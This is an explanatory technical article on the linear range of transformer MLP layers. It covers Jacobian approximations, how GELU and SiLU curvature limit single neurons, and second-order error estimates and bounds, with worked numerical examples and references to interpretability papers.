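# How far inputs can move before linear approximations of transformer MLPs break down

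## What a linear approximation of an MLP predicts and how its error is measured

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks produce their outputs, largely by changing values inside a network and observing the effect on later computations. Often they estimate this effect instead of running the experiment, by multiplying the change by a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. The estimate is exact only for vanishingly small changes, but researchers often study large ones. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, much of the error comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers.

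### The residual stream and the MLP

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a memory that all layers share. A layer never overwrites it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the update as two additions:

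x′ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention (Attn) brings in information from other positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. The vector has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, the main model Patrawala and colleagues study.

Most models normalize the residual stream before each attention and MLP sublayer. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Doubling the whole residual stream therefore leaves the MLP's input unchanged, so the size of a change to the stream matters relative to the size of the vector it is added to. However, Gemma 2 also normalizes each sublayer's output, and OLMo 2 normalizes only the output.

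The MLP itself has three stages. A first weight matrix W₁ projects the input up to a wider hidden layer, often four times as wide. Each hidden neuron thereby gets a single number, its pre-activation z, and applies a nonlinear activation function σ to it, such as GELU or SiLU. A second matrix W₂ projects the results back down. If x now stands for the normalized input and the constant bias terms drop out, the MLP is

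m(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

Many recent models use a gated version, which multiplies two such hidden signals. In the plain version, σ is the only nonlinear part, so without it a linear prediction would be exact for a change of any size.

### The Jacobian and the linear prediction

Let δ be a step, meaning a vector added to an activation. The first-order Taylor approximation is

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian at x. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The chain rule gives J = W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope σ′(z) of each hidden neuron. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) builds the same kind of product for every layer of an ordinary feed-forward network and sends small perturbations through the layers one after another.

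The approximation goes wrong because the factor D in the product uses the activation function's slopes at the starting point, but a step in the input changes the pre-activations and therefore the slopes.

For example, an MLP with one input, one GELU neuron and both weights equal to 1 has an output of 0.841 and a slope of 1.083 at x = 1. For a step of +0.1, the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.108, and the true rise is 0.109. For a step of −2, it predicts a fall of 2.17, but the true fall is only 1.00 because the neuron's output flattens out below zero, which the slope at x = 1 doesn't capture.

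Two other linear maps in the literature look similar but serve different purposes. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) fits one matrix to an MLP by least squares over 10,000 tokens of text, so its map describes average behaviour across many inputs rather than the response around one of them. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) holds certain nonlinear factors constant during differentiation to construct a "detached" Jacobian, which reproduces a model's output embedding at one input with a relative error of about one in a million. This accuracy at an input x is not evidence that the Jacobian accurately predicts the output at x + δ.

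### Test perturbations, patches and steering vectors

Steps come from three sources, and they differ in who or what sets their size.

The experimenter chooses the size of a test perturbation, usually to check the approximation itself. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) add and subtract 0.1 times a chosen direction before a given layer, then estimate a slope from the difference between the two results. Patrawala and colleagues instead add the preceding layer's own contribution, scaled by factors from −0.5 to 0.5.

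In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one detail, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, for example, pairs the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version in which Mary gives the bag. The step is the difference between the two activations, so its size depends on the prompts and is not constrained to be small.

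A steering vector is a fixed direction v that researchers add to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes one standard method, which records activations on examples that show a behaviour and on matching examples that do not, then takes the mean difference. The step is αv, where the user chooses the coefficient α. Users usually want a visible change in behaviour, so they tend to choose a larger α.

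How far the activation moves depends on the length of v as well as its coefficient. The relative step size, the length of δ divided by the length of the activation it is added to, is easier to compare across layers and models than the coefficient alone.

### Why researchers linearize

The main advantage of a linear approximation is that it takes little compute. Activation patching needs one run of the model for every activation tested. Attribution patching uses a gradient instead, so two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every activation. Nanda calculates that patching each attention head at each position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, a speed-up of roughly 30,000 times. The estimate for an MLP layer is also the sum of the estimates for its neurons, whereas the effects of real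 interventions need not add up this way.

The other advantage of Jacobians is that multiplying those of successive layers gives a matrix that maps a direction in an early layer to one in a late layer. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations* averages the Jacobian from a given layer to the last over a thousand prompts, then uses it to rank the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Nettasinghe and Joseph used chained Jacobians, compressed to 32 dimensions, to predict at which layers a small push will most affect a final score. In GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured profiles had rank correlations of 0.99 or higher, though the pushes were small by design. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses layer Jacobians to compute steering interventions with a method from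 control engineering.

### Linearization error and linear range

The error of the linear prediction is m(x + δ) − m(x) − Jδ. Its length alone means little, since an error of 0.2 is negligible if the output moved by 50 but makes the prediction useless if the output moved by 0.1. Researchers therefore divide the length by another quantity, which varies between papers.

Patrawala and colleagues divide by the true change. This gives the natural reading of "percent error", but it requires running the intervention. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, want to flag bad gradient estimates before anyone runs the patch, so they divide by the linear prediction, which is available in advance. Either ratio explodes when its denominator is close to zero, as the one-neuron MLP shows:

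| Start | Step | True change | Linear prediction | Gap ÷ prediction | Gap ÷ true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | 0.109 | 0.108 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | −1 | −0.841 | −1.083 | 22% | 29% |
| 1 | −2 | −1.000 | −2.167 | 54% | 117% |
| −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.0003 | −0.158 | 100% | about 62,000% |
| −0.75 | +1 | 0.320 | 0.0008 | about 41,000% | 100% |

GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and is lowest at an input near −0.75. The step from −0.4 to −1.2 crosses this dip, and the output ends almost where it started. For a step that starts at the bottom of the dip, the slope is nearly zero, so the linear approximation predicts almost no change. The percentages in the last two rows are enormous, but the gaps themselves are ordinary, at 0.16 and 0.32.

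When the error is small, dividing the gap by the linear prediction or by the true change gives nearly the same result. If the gap is a fraction e of the linear prediction, with e below 1, it is between e/(1 + e) and e/(1 − e) of the true change. An error of 5% of the linear prediction is 4.8% to 5.3% of the true change, but an error of 50% could be anything from 33% to 100%. Large percentages from papers that divide by different quantities therefore need converting before they are compared.

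Relative error is undefined when the linear prediction is zero, so Zhang and Wang bound the absolute error in that case. In their accuracy tests, they divide the error by the range of true effects across components. Skifstad and colleagues divide the tracking errors of their steering method by the typical size of an activation at that layer. That denominator never comes near zero, but it can make the approximation look more accurate than it is, because an error of 1% of the activation's size may still be larger than the entire effect of the step.

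Linearization error is the size of the gap divided by the size of the linear prediction, unless another denominator is stated. The linear range along a given direction is how far the input can move before this error first reaches a chosen tolerance. Larger steps are outside the range even if the error falls below the tolerance again.

The linear range depends on the starting point, the direction and the error tolerance, so one network can have many linear ranges. In the one-neuron example, starting from x = 1 with a tolerance of 10%, the range is about 0.56 downward and unlimited upward, because the upward error never exceeds 8%. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a study of steering directions, uses a default tolerance of 0.5, which lets the higher-order corrections grow to half the size of the linear effect. A tolerance of 5% would give a much shorter range from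 the same data.

### One MLP, a whole layer, a final score

"The model is linear up to here" can refer to at least three different predicted quantities.

The narrowest target for a linear approximation is the output of one MLP. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) works at this level. It trains two sparse autoencoders, one on the MLP's input and one on its output, and each re-expresses an activation as a few active features. The training also pushes the Jacobian between the two sets of features to have few non-zero entries.

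A whole layer also includes attention and normalization, and its relative error depends on which output is predicted. Patrawala and colleagues predict what the layer adds to the residual stream. Skifstad and colleagues predict the new residual stream, which includes the old one and so carries the step δ through unchanged. The gap between the prediction and the true value is the same in both cases, but it is divided by a different quantity. In the one-neuron example, a step of −1 from x = 1 gives an error of 22% for the MLP's output and 12% for input plus output, although the approximation is no better in the second case.

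The adjustment can also increase the relative error. Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven model families, layers partly undo what the previous layer added, and along some directions they undo it almost completely. For a step in such a direction, δ and the layer's predicted response nearly cancel, so the same gap is divided by a much smaller number.

The broadest quantity is a final score, which is what attribution patching predicts. It could be the log-probability of the correct next token or a logit difference (logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities). The step's effect passes through every later layer, and the score adds its own curvature. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two possible tokens a probability of 0.9, and a step raises the logit difference by exactly 2, as the linear approximation predicted. The log-probability has a slope of 0.1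 with respect to the logit difference, so its predicted rise is 0.2, from −0.105 to +0.095. That value is impossible because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. The true rise is 0.09, so the prediction is more than twice the true rise even though everything up to the logits was linear. Nanda prefers logit differences partly because they are closer to linear in the final residual stream.

A score is also a single number, which makes near-zero denominators far more common. Its predicted change is zero whenever the step is perpendicular to one gradient vector, while the predicted change in a 4,096-entry output is zero only if the change in every entry is zero.

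A linear range measured for one of these quantities does not carry over to another. An MLP may respond very nonlinearly in directions that don't affect the final score, or it may respond almost linearly while later layers respond nonlinearly to its output. Zhang and Wang found a correlation of only 0.04 between the curvature of individual neurons and the curvature of the final score.

### Directions and linear responses

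Discussions of "linearity" in language models often conflate two claims. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, so adding a direction adds the concept. The other claim is that the network's response to a step is proportional to the step. Nettasinghe and Joseph point out that the theory behind the first claim is largely static, because it explains why a direction might encode a meaning but not how a change along that direction propagates through the remaining layers.

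Although each layer only adds to the residual stream, adding a vector v at one layer does not simply add v to the final vector. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the final vector is the sum of all the layers' contributions, but adding v changes the input to every later layer. Those layers' contributions then change too, mainly because of the MLP nonlinearity and the normalization. The note adds that calling the network "linear" because its output is a sum is empty, since a network with no residual connections would also qualify, with a weight of one on the last contribution and zero on the others.

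A network might respond in proportion to movement along a random direction that has no interpretable meaning. A direction can also pass the usual tests of meaning even though its linear range is tiny, as *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* reports for steering directions in several model families. Steering may still work well beyond that range, but the Jacobian no longer explains why it works.

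## How GELU and SiLU curvature limits a single neuron

The activation function is the only nonlinear part of an ungated MLP, so the error of the linear prediction starts in single neurons. When the MLP's normalized input changes by some vector, a neuron's pre-activation z changes by δ, the dot product of that vector with the neuron's input weights. In this section, f is the activation function and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic sigmoid. The linear prediction for the change in the neuron's output is f′(z)δ. The neuron's output weights scale the predicted and true changes equally, so they don't affect the relative error.

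### Three activation functions

ReLU outputs the pre-activation z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so the linear prediction is exact until z changes sign.

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. ReLU multiplies its input z by 1 or 0 depending on the sign, while GELU multiplies it by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU uses the sigmoid σ(z) in place of Φ(z). The same paper named SiLU but found that it performed worse than GELU. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) proposed SiLU for agents that play Tetris and Atari games. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) found a slightly more general form, Swish, through an automated search.

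Elfwing and colleagues give the derivatives of SiLU, and *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives the derivatives of GELU and their extreme values. In the table, φ is the standard normal density.

| | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| f(z) | zΦ(z) | zσ(z) |
| Slope f′(z) | Φ(z) + zφ(z) | σ(z)(1 + z(1 − σ(z))) |
| Curvature f″(z) | φ(z)(2 − z²) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(2 + z(1 − 2σ(z))) |
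| Peak curvature, at z = 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Curvature changes sign at | ±√2, about ±1.41 | about ±2.40 |
| Lowest and highest slope | −0.13 and 1.13 | −0.10 and 1.10 |
| Lowest output | −0.17, near z = −0.75 | −0.28, near z = −1.28 |

ReLU, GELU and SiLU are all nearly flat far below zero and have a slope of about 1 far above it. Each function's total curvature is therefore 1. ReLU has all of it at zero, GELU has most of it within about 1.4 of zero, and SiLU spreads it more widely.

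The gap between the true change and the linear prediction depends on all the curvature between the start and the end of the step. Taylor's theorem gives it exactly:

f(z + δ) − f(z) − f′(z)δ = ∫₀^δ (δ − t) f″(z + t) dt

Curvature at each point along the path contributes to the linear approximation's error in proportion to the distance remaining, because a change in slope affects the rest of the step.

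### A neuron that starts at zero

Curvature is highest at z = 0, and the error there has a simple formula. *Loop-μP* (2026), a paper on training transformers that reuse their layers, splits the two functions like this:

GELU(z) = z/2 + z(Φ(z) − ½)

SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2)

GELU and SiLU both have a slope of ½ at zero, so the linear approximation predicts that a step of δ from zero changes the output by δ/2. The relative error, which is the size of the gap between the actual and predicted changes divided by the size of the predicted change, is 2Φ(|δ|) − 1 for GELU and tanh(|δ|/2) for SiLU.

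| Step from z = 0, up or down | GELU error | SiLU error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 24% |
| 1 | 68% | 46% |
| 2 | 95% | 76% |

The GELU error formula also gives the probability that a normal variable lands within |δ| standard deviations of its mean, so a step of 1 gives an error of 68%. With a tolerance of 10%, the linear range is about 0.13 for GELU and 0.20 for SiLU. A tolerance of 50% extends these ranges to only 0.67 and 1.10.

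From a starting input of 0, the linear prediction is too small for upward steps and too large for downward ones. The predicted change for a step of size 1 is 0.50 in either direction, but GELU rises by 0.84 for a step of +1 and falls by only 0.16 for a step of −1. As the step grows, the error approaches 100% of the predicted change, because the actual change approaches twice the prediction for upward steps and zero for downward ones.

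*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) treats SiLU, GELU and ReLU as members of one family, zσ(βz). Setting β to 1 gives SiLU, setting it to 1.7 gives a close approximation of GELU, and ReLU is the limit as β goes to infinity. Raising β from 1 shrinks the SiLU curve by a factor of β both horizontally and vertically, so the linear range from zero shrinks by the same factor. Dividing SiLU's range of 0.20 by 1.7 gives 0.12, close to GELU's 0.13. A ReLU neuron whose input is just above zero has almost no downward range.

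### An open neuron

A GELU neuron at z = 2 has a slope of 1.09 and a curvature of −0.11. A step of +1 raises the output by 1.04, while the linear approximation predicts 1.09, an error of 4%. The approximation also holds for longer upward steps, with an error below 8%, because the true slope approaches 1.

The linear prediction is less reliable for downward steps because they cross the bend around zero. For a step of −3, GELU's predicted change is −3.26 and the true change is −2.11, an error of 35% of the prediction. ReLU's error is nearly the same, 33%, because its output stops falling once z reaches zero. Most of the GELU error here therefore comes from the neuron switching off, which would happen with any of these functions, and little comes from GELU's smoothness.

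With a tolerance of 10%, the downward range from z = 2 is 2.2 for ReLU, 2.0 for GELU and 1.4 for SiLU. SiLU has a longer range than GELU from zero but a shorter one here, because its wider bend begins to lower the slope sooner. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) measures an activation function's curvature by a single number, the maximum of its second derivative, which is lower for SiLU than for GELU. This correctly predicts that SiLU has the longer range from zero, but it gives the wrong order for a neuron that starts open and then closes.

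### A closed neuron that opens

At z = −3, a GELU neuron is almost off. Its output is −0.004, its slope is −0.012, and its curvature is −0.031, about 1/26 of the peak in magnitude. For a step of +4, to z = 1, the linear approximation predicts that the output falls by about 0.05, but it rises by 0.85. The error is about 19 times the size of the predicted change.

As the input rises from −3, GELU's output first falls, then climbs. The slope at −3 reflects only the start of the dip, so the linear prediction misses the climb. SiLU behaves similarly. For a step from −3 to 1, the linear prediction is −0.35, but the true change is +0.87. A ReLU neuron with a negative input has a slope of exactly zero, so the linear approximation predicts no change for any step, even one that makes the input positive and activates the neuron.

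Starting from a more negative z makes the neuron look more linear but doesn't improve the prediction. At z = −5, GELU's curvature is only −0.00003. For a step from there to z = 1, the linear approximation predicts a change of −0.00004, but the output actually changes by +0.84.

As in the earlier one-neuron examples, a small denominator inflates these percentages. The closed neuron that opens has a relative error of about 1,900% but an absolute gap of 0.89, while the open neuron that closes has a relative error of about 35% and an absolute gap of 1.14. The absolute gaps matter more in a whole MLP, where the contributions of thousands of neurons add up. Small denominators also explain why a closed neuron can have a short linear range when error is measured relatively. From z = −3, GELU's upward range at a 10% tolerance is only about 0.07, shorter than from zero, but the output moves by less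 than 0.001 over that range.

Small curvature at the starting point does not guarantee a long linear range. The clearest case is z = √2. GELU's curvature is exactly zero at ±√2, although Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the function as having curvature at all points. A neuron at √2 has a downward range of only about 1.06 at a 10% tolerance, because the bend around zero is close by. An estimate based on the local curvature alone would give a much larger range.

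### When a second-order correction helps

An obvious improvement is to add the next Taylor term, ½f″(z)δ². For short steps, this term also gives an estimate of the relative linearization error, |f″(z)δ / 2f′(z)|. At z = 0, the estimate is 0.80|δ| for GELU and 0.50|δ| for SiLU, so a 10% tolerance allows steps of up to 0.125 and 0.20, almost the same as the exact limits.

The table shows the correction's effect on the GELU cases above and on a longer step from zero. Both error columns give the remaining gap divided by the linear prediction.

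| Start | Step | True change | Linear prediction | Linear error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0.346 | 0.250 | 38% | 2% |
| 0 | +1 | 0.841 | 0.500 | 68% | 12% |
| 0 | +3 | 2.996 | 1.500 | 100% | 140% |
| 2 | +1 | 1.041 | 1.085 | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | −3 | −2.113 | −3.256 | 35% | 50% |
| −3 | +4 | 0.845 | −0.048 | about 1,900% | about 2,400% |

The correction works well when the curvature stays close to its starting value over most of the step. For a step of +1 from zero, it cuts the error to about a sixth. But it treats the curvature as constant, while GELU's falls from 0.80 at z = 0 to zero at z = 1.41, so the correction overshoots on longer steps. Beyond a step of about 2.5, it increases the error.

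For the open neuron that closes, the correction has the wrong sign because the curvature at z = 2 is slightly negative, while the step crosses the strong positive curvature around zero. A SiLU neuron still has positive curvature at z = 2, so its correction has the right sign, but it is far too small and reduces the error only from 38% to 31%.

The same problem is worse for the closed neuron. Its curvature at z = −3 is negative, so the second-order correction lowers the predicted change from −0.05 to −0.30, while the true change is +0.85. A large second-order term at the starting point is a useful warning that the linear prediction may be wrong, but a small one is only weak evidence that it is accurate, since the bend may lie further along the path.

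### Where pre-activations lie in trained models

Most neurons start on the closed side, where the pre-activation is negative. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured the share of negative pre-activations in the early and middle layers of sixteen models. The share was 62% to 83% in ten models with gated MLPs, where the relevant pre-activation is the gate's. It was 79% to 88% in three ungated GELU models (Pythia-160m, GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium) and 97% in OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU.

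Other measurements agree. *Mixture-of-Channels* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) reports that about 70% of SiLU inputs in LLaMA-2 are negative. After Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the activation functions of Falcon 7B and Llama 7B with ReLU and trained the models a little further, 94% of the activations in Falcon and 62% in Llama were exactly zero. The distribution of pre-activations barely changed during training, so the original models must have had roughly the same shares of negative pre-activations.

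A neuron with a negative pre-activation could be at −0.3, in the middle of the bend, or at −5, far from it. Which is more common depends on how widely the values spread. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow a normal distribution with 80% of the values below zero. If the standard deviation is 1, about 70% of them lie within √2 of zero, where GELU's curvature is positive. If it is 3, only 26% do. We therefore can't tell from the share of negative values alone whether the typical starting point is close to the z = 0 case or the z = −3 case.

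*Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in Falcon, BLOOMZ and LLaMA2 models, about 65% of a neuron's inputs fell within roughly a fifth of its total range. Hu and colleagues compress models by fitting a straight line to the activation function over that part of the range. But a few extreme values can stretch the total range, so a fifth of it may still be wide compared with GELU's linear range, which extends 0.13 from zero. The rare inputs also matter a great deal. Replacing GELU with a fitted line everywhere in Falcon-7B reduced accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from 75% to 0.

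GELU and SiLU are close to straight lines for large positive inputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats strongly active gated neurons as approximately a product of two linear signals, which requires the activation function to be nearly linear in that range.

Errors on the closed side can matter even though the outputs there are small and negative. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set negative pre-activations to zero in the neurons whose distributions were furthest from normal. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each MLP layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so the models became much worse at predicting text. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had a far smaller effect.

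Some real neurons are usually closed but open on certain inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models from five training runs and found that 1% to 5% of neurons activate on the same inputs in every run. These neurons usually have negative pre-activations but occasionally have very positive ones. One of them activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. If a researcher patches in activations from a prompt with a comma, that neuron opens, and its slope on the original prompt predicts little of the change. Most of the other neurons had roughly normal pre-activation distributions, without the long positive tail.

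Dam and Gopalakrishnan also measured how often one large step changes a neuron's sign. They took the input to an MLP and subtracted everything the previous layer had added to the residual stream. This opened or closed 9% to 13% of the gates in the gated models. These neurons accounted for only 3.4% to 6.0% of the total activation, so they were less active than average. Some of the other neurons could still have moved through part of the bend without changing sign, as a GELU neuron does when it goes from z = 2 to z = 0.1.

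## The second-order term of a whole MLP

An MLP's linearization error is the sum of its neurons' errors, each multiplied by that neuron's output weights. Large errors in thousands of neurons may therefore cancel, and many small ones may add up to a large error. For short steps, most of the error usually comes from the second-order term, which has a simple formula.

### Deriving the Jacobian and the second-order term

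With the bias terms restored, an ungated MLP is

m(x) = W_out g(W_in x + b)

where W_in and W_out are the two weight matrices, b is the bias and g is the activation function. Let wᵢ be row i of W_in, which holds neuron i's input weights, and let vᵢ be column i of W_out, which holds its output weights. The neuron's pre-activation is zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ.

A step δ in the normalized input x shifts this pre-activation by dᵢ = wᵢ·δ. Expanding g around zᵢ gives

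g(zᵢ + dᵢ) = g(zᵢ) + g′(zᵢ)dᵢ + ½g″(zᵢ)dᵢ² + …

Multiplying by vᵢ and summing over the neurons gives the expansion of the whole MLP:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + Σ vᵢ g′(zᵢ)dᵢ + ½ Σ vᵢ g″(zᵢ)dᵢ²

The sum with the slopes g′ is the linear prediction Jδ, and the sum with the curvatures g″ is the second-order term. In matrix form they are

J = W_out diag(g′(z)) W_in

second-order term = ½ W_out [g″(z) ⊙ (W_in δ)²]

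where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and the square also applies to each entry.

The factor (W_in δ)² is the square of how far the step moves each neuron's input, so doubling the step quadruples the term and reversing the step leaves it unchanged. The factor g″(z) is each neuron's curvature at the starting point, given by the GELU and SiLU formulas above. W_out determines the direction of each neuron's error in the output, and so whether two errors reinforce each other or cancel.

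*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives the Hessian of a fully connected network of any depth. For a single hidden layer, *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) writes the Hessian as a sum over neurons. Neuron i, with input weights wᵢ, contributes the matrix wᵢwᵢᵀ multiplied by the second derivative of its activation and by its output weight. No term involves two neurons, because neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other.

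The formula above gives the second-order term for one step without building the Hessians, which for an MLP with 4,096 outputs would be 4,096 matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns. It needs only one multiplication by W_in and one by W_out, about as much work as running the MLP once.

### A quadratic estimate of the linear range

Write the step as δ = tu, where u is a direction of length 1 and t is the step's length. The linear prediction grows with t and the second-order term with t², so their ratio is

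(t/2) · ‖W_out[g″(z) ⊙ (W_in u)²]‖ / ‖Ju‖

Setting this equal to the tolerance ε and solving for t gives an estimate of the linear range:

t ≈ 2ε‖Ju‖ / ‖W_out[g″(z) ⊙ (W_in u)²]‖

For a single neuron, this matches the short-step estimate given earlier. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* adds a third-derivative term to a similar formula.

The estimate is the same for u and −u, although the true ranges can differ greatly. For the GELU neuron at z = 1, the estimate is 0.90 in both directions, while the true range is 0.56 downward and unlimited upward.

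The second-order estimate fails completely for ReLU. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) notes that this kind of second-derivative term vanishes wherever a network is locally linear. The estimated range for a ReLU MLP is therefore infinite, even when a small change in the input would switch a neuron off.

A small second-order term doesn't guarantee that the linear approximation holds over a long range, because the first-order term may be small too. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient and call the result normalized curvature. When they trained an image classifier, penalizing large gradients gave a smaller average Hessian than their low-curvature design (777 against 1,144) but a higher normalized curvature (89 against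 70).

Like the linear fits mentioned earlier, a quadratic function fitted to an MLP over many inputs differs from a Taylor expansion at one of them. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives such quadratic fits by least squares and reports that they explain over 95% of the variance in network outputs. For one GELU neuron with standard normal pre-activations, the fitted curvature is 0.42, the average of g″, while a Taylor expansion at zero uses g″(0) = 0.80.

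### A three-neuron example

An example MLP has one input, one output and three GELU neurons. Neuron A's pre-activation starts near zero, where GELU bends. B starts open, with a positive pre-activation, and C starts closed, with a negative one. A step of length t raises the pre-activations of A and C by t and lowers B's by t.

| Neuron | Starting z | Shift | Output weight | Linear prediction | Second-order term |
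|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +t | +1 | 0.500t | 0.399t² |
| B | 2 | −t | −1 | 1.085t | 0.054t² |
| C | −3 | +t | +1 | −0.012t | −0.016t² |
| Total | | | | 1.573t | 0.437t² |

For a tolerance of 10%, the quadratic estimate of the linear range is 0.1 × 1.573/0.437 = 0.36, and the true range is 0.37. The next table gives the change in output at several step lengths. In both error columns, the error is the difference between the actual and predicted change, divided by the linear prediction.

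| Step | True change | Linear prediction | With second-order term | Linear error | Error with second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.162 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.787 | 0.896 | 13% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.913 | 1.573 | 2.011 | 22% | 6% |
| 3 | 5.113 | 4.720 | 8.657 | 8% | 75% |
| 10 | 18.96 | 15.73 | 59.48 | 21% | 258% |
| 100 | 198.96 | 157.33 | 4,531.5 | 26% | 2,754% |

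The second-order term improves the prediction a great deal up to a step of about 1. By a step of 3, it makes the prediction much worse, mainly because it overshoots for A, as it did for the single neuron at zero.

At a step of 3, A's output is 1.50 higher than predicted and B's contribution is 1.14 lower. These errors mostly cancel, so the linear error falls to 8% even though no neuron has become more linear. The linear range is still 0.37.

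Changing B's output weight from −1 to +1 leaves every neuron's slope, curvature and shift unchanged. But B's linear contribution now opposes A's, so the total prediction shrinks to −0.597t. The linear range falls by about half, to 0.18.

### Remainder bounds and why they are pessimistic

The second-order term is itself an approximation, but a bound on the curvature gives a guaranteed limit on the error. If |g″| never exceeds M, Taylor's theorem gives

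‖m(x + δ) − m(x) − Jδ‖ ≤ ½M Σ ‖vᵢ‖dᵢ²

with M = 0.80 for GELU and 0.50 for SiLU. In the three-neuron example, this guarantees an error below 10% only for steps up to 0.13, about a third of the true range.

The bound uses the peak curvature for every neuron, although only neurons with pre-activations near zero have it. It also adds the lengths of the individual errors, as if they all pointed the same way in the output. If their directions are random, n errors of equal size add up to a vector about √n times as long as one error, while the bound is n times as long. For an MLP with 16,384 hidden neurons, this alone makes the bound about 128 times too large.

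A looser version avoids computing the individual shifts:

‖m(x + δ) − m(x) − Jδ‖ ≤ ½M‖W_out‖‖W_in‖²‖δ‖²

The norm of each matrix is the most it can stretch any vector, so this version also assumes that the step lies along the direction W_in stretches most and that the resulting errors lie along the direction W_out stretches most.

Singla and Feizi compared their bounds on curvature with the curvature they measured in sigmoid networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. For a network with one hidden layer, the highest curvature they found on test images averaged 7.2, while their bound was 72. With three hidden layers, the measured value was 87 and the bound was about 344,000. Bounds for deep networks multiply the worst cases of successive layers, so they become much looser than the bound for one MLP.

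A tighter bound uses the highest curvature each neuron can reach during the step, as Sharifi and Fazlyab do. For a GELU neuron that starts at −4 and moves by at most 1, this makes the bound 26 times smaller. The improvement can be modest in practice. When Singla and Feizi used local bounds to certify how far an image could change without altering a classifier's decision, the average certified distance for an ordinary network with one hidden layer rose only from 0.50 to 0.58. Local bounds still assume that the errors add up rather than cancel.

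### How errors add up when output weights have random signs

We can estimate the typical error, rather than a guaranteed limit, by assuming that the output weights have random signs and that the shifts dᵢ are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, independently of the starting pre-activations.

In each output coordinate, the linear prediction is a sum of n terms with random signs. Its typical size is √n times the root mean square (rms) of one term, which is c·s·rms(g′), where c is the rms output weight. The second-order term is also a sum with random signs. The mean of dᵢ⁴ is 3s⁴ for a normal distribution, so the rms of dᵢ² is √3·s², and each term has an rms of ½c·√3·s²·rms(g″). Dividing the second-order size by the first-order size gives

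ratio ≈ (√3/2) · s · rms(g″)/rms(g′)

The typical error and the linear prediction both grow in proportion to √n, so their ratio doesn't depend on the MLP's width.

The ratio depends on the neurons' starting pre-activations. The table gives the ratio for GELU with three normal distributions of pre-activations. In two of them, 80% of the values are negative, as in an earlier example.

| Starting pre-activations | Ratio | Shift size s at which the ratio reaches 10% |
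|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.67s | 0.15 |
| 80% negative, standard deviation 1 | 0.96s | 0.10 |
| 80% negative, standard deviation 3 | 0.52s | 0.19 |

The linear approximation holds over a longer range when pre-activations are more widely spread, because fewer neurons start in the curved part of the activation function. In all three cases, the error reaches the 10% tolerance after a typical shift of only 0.1 to 0.2.

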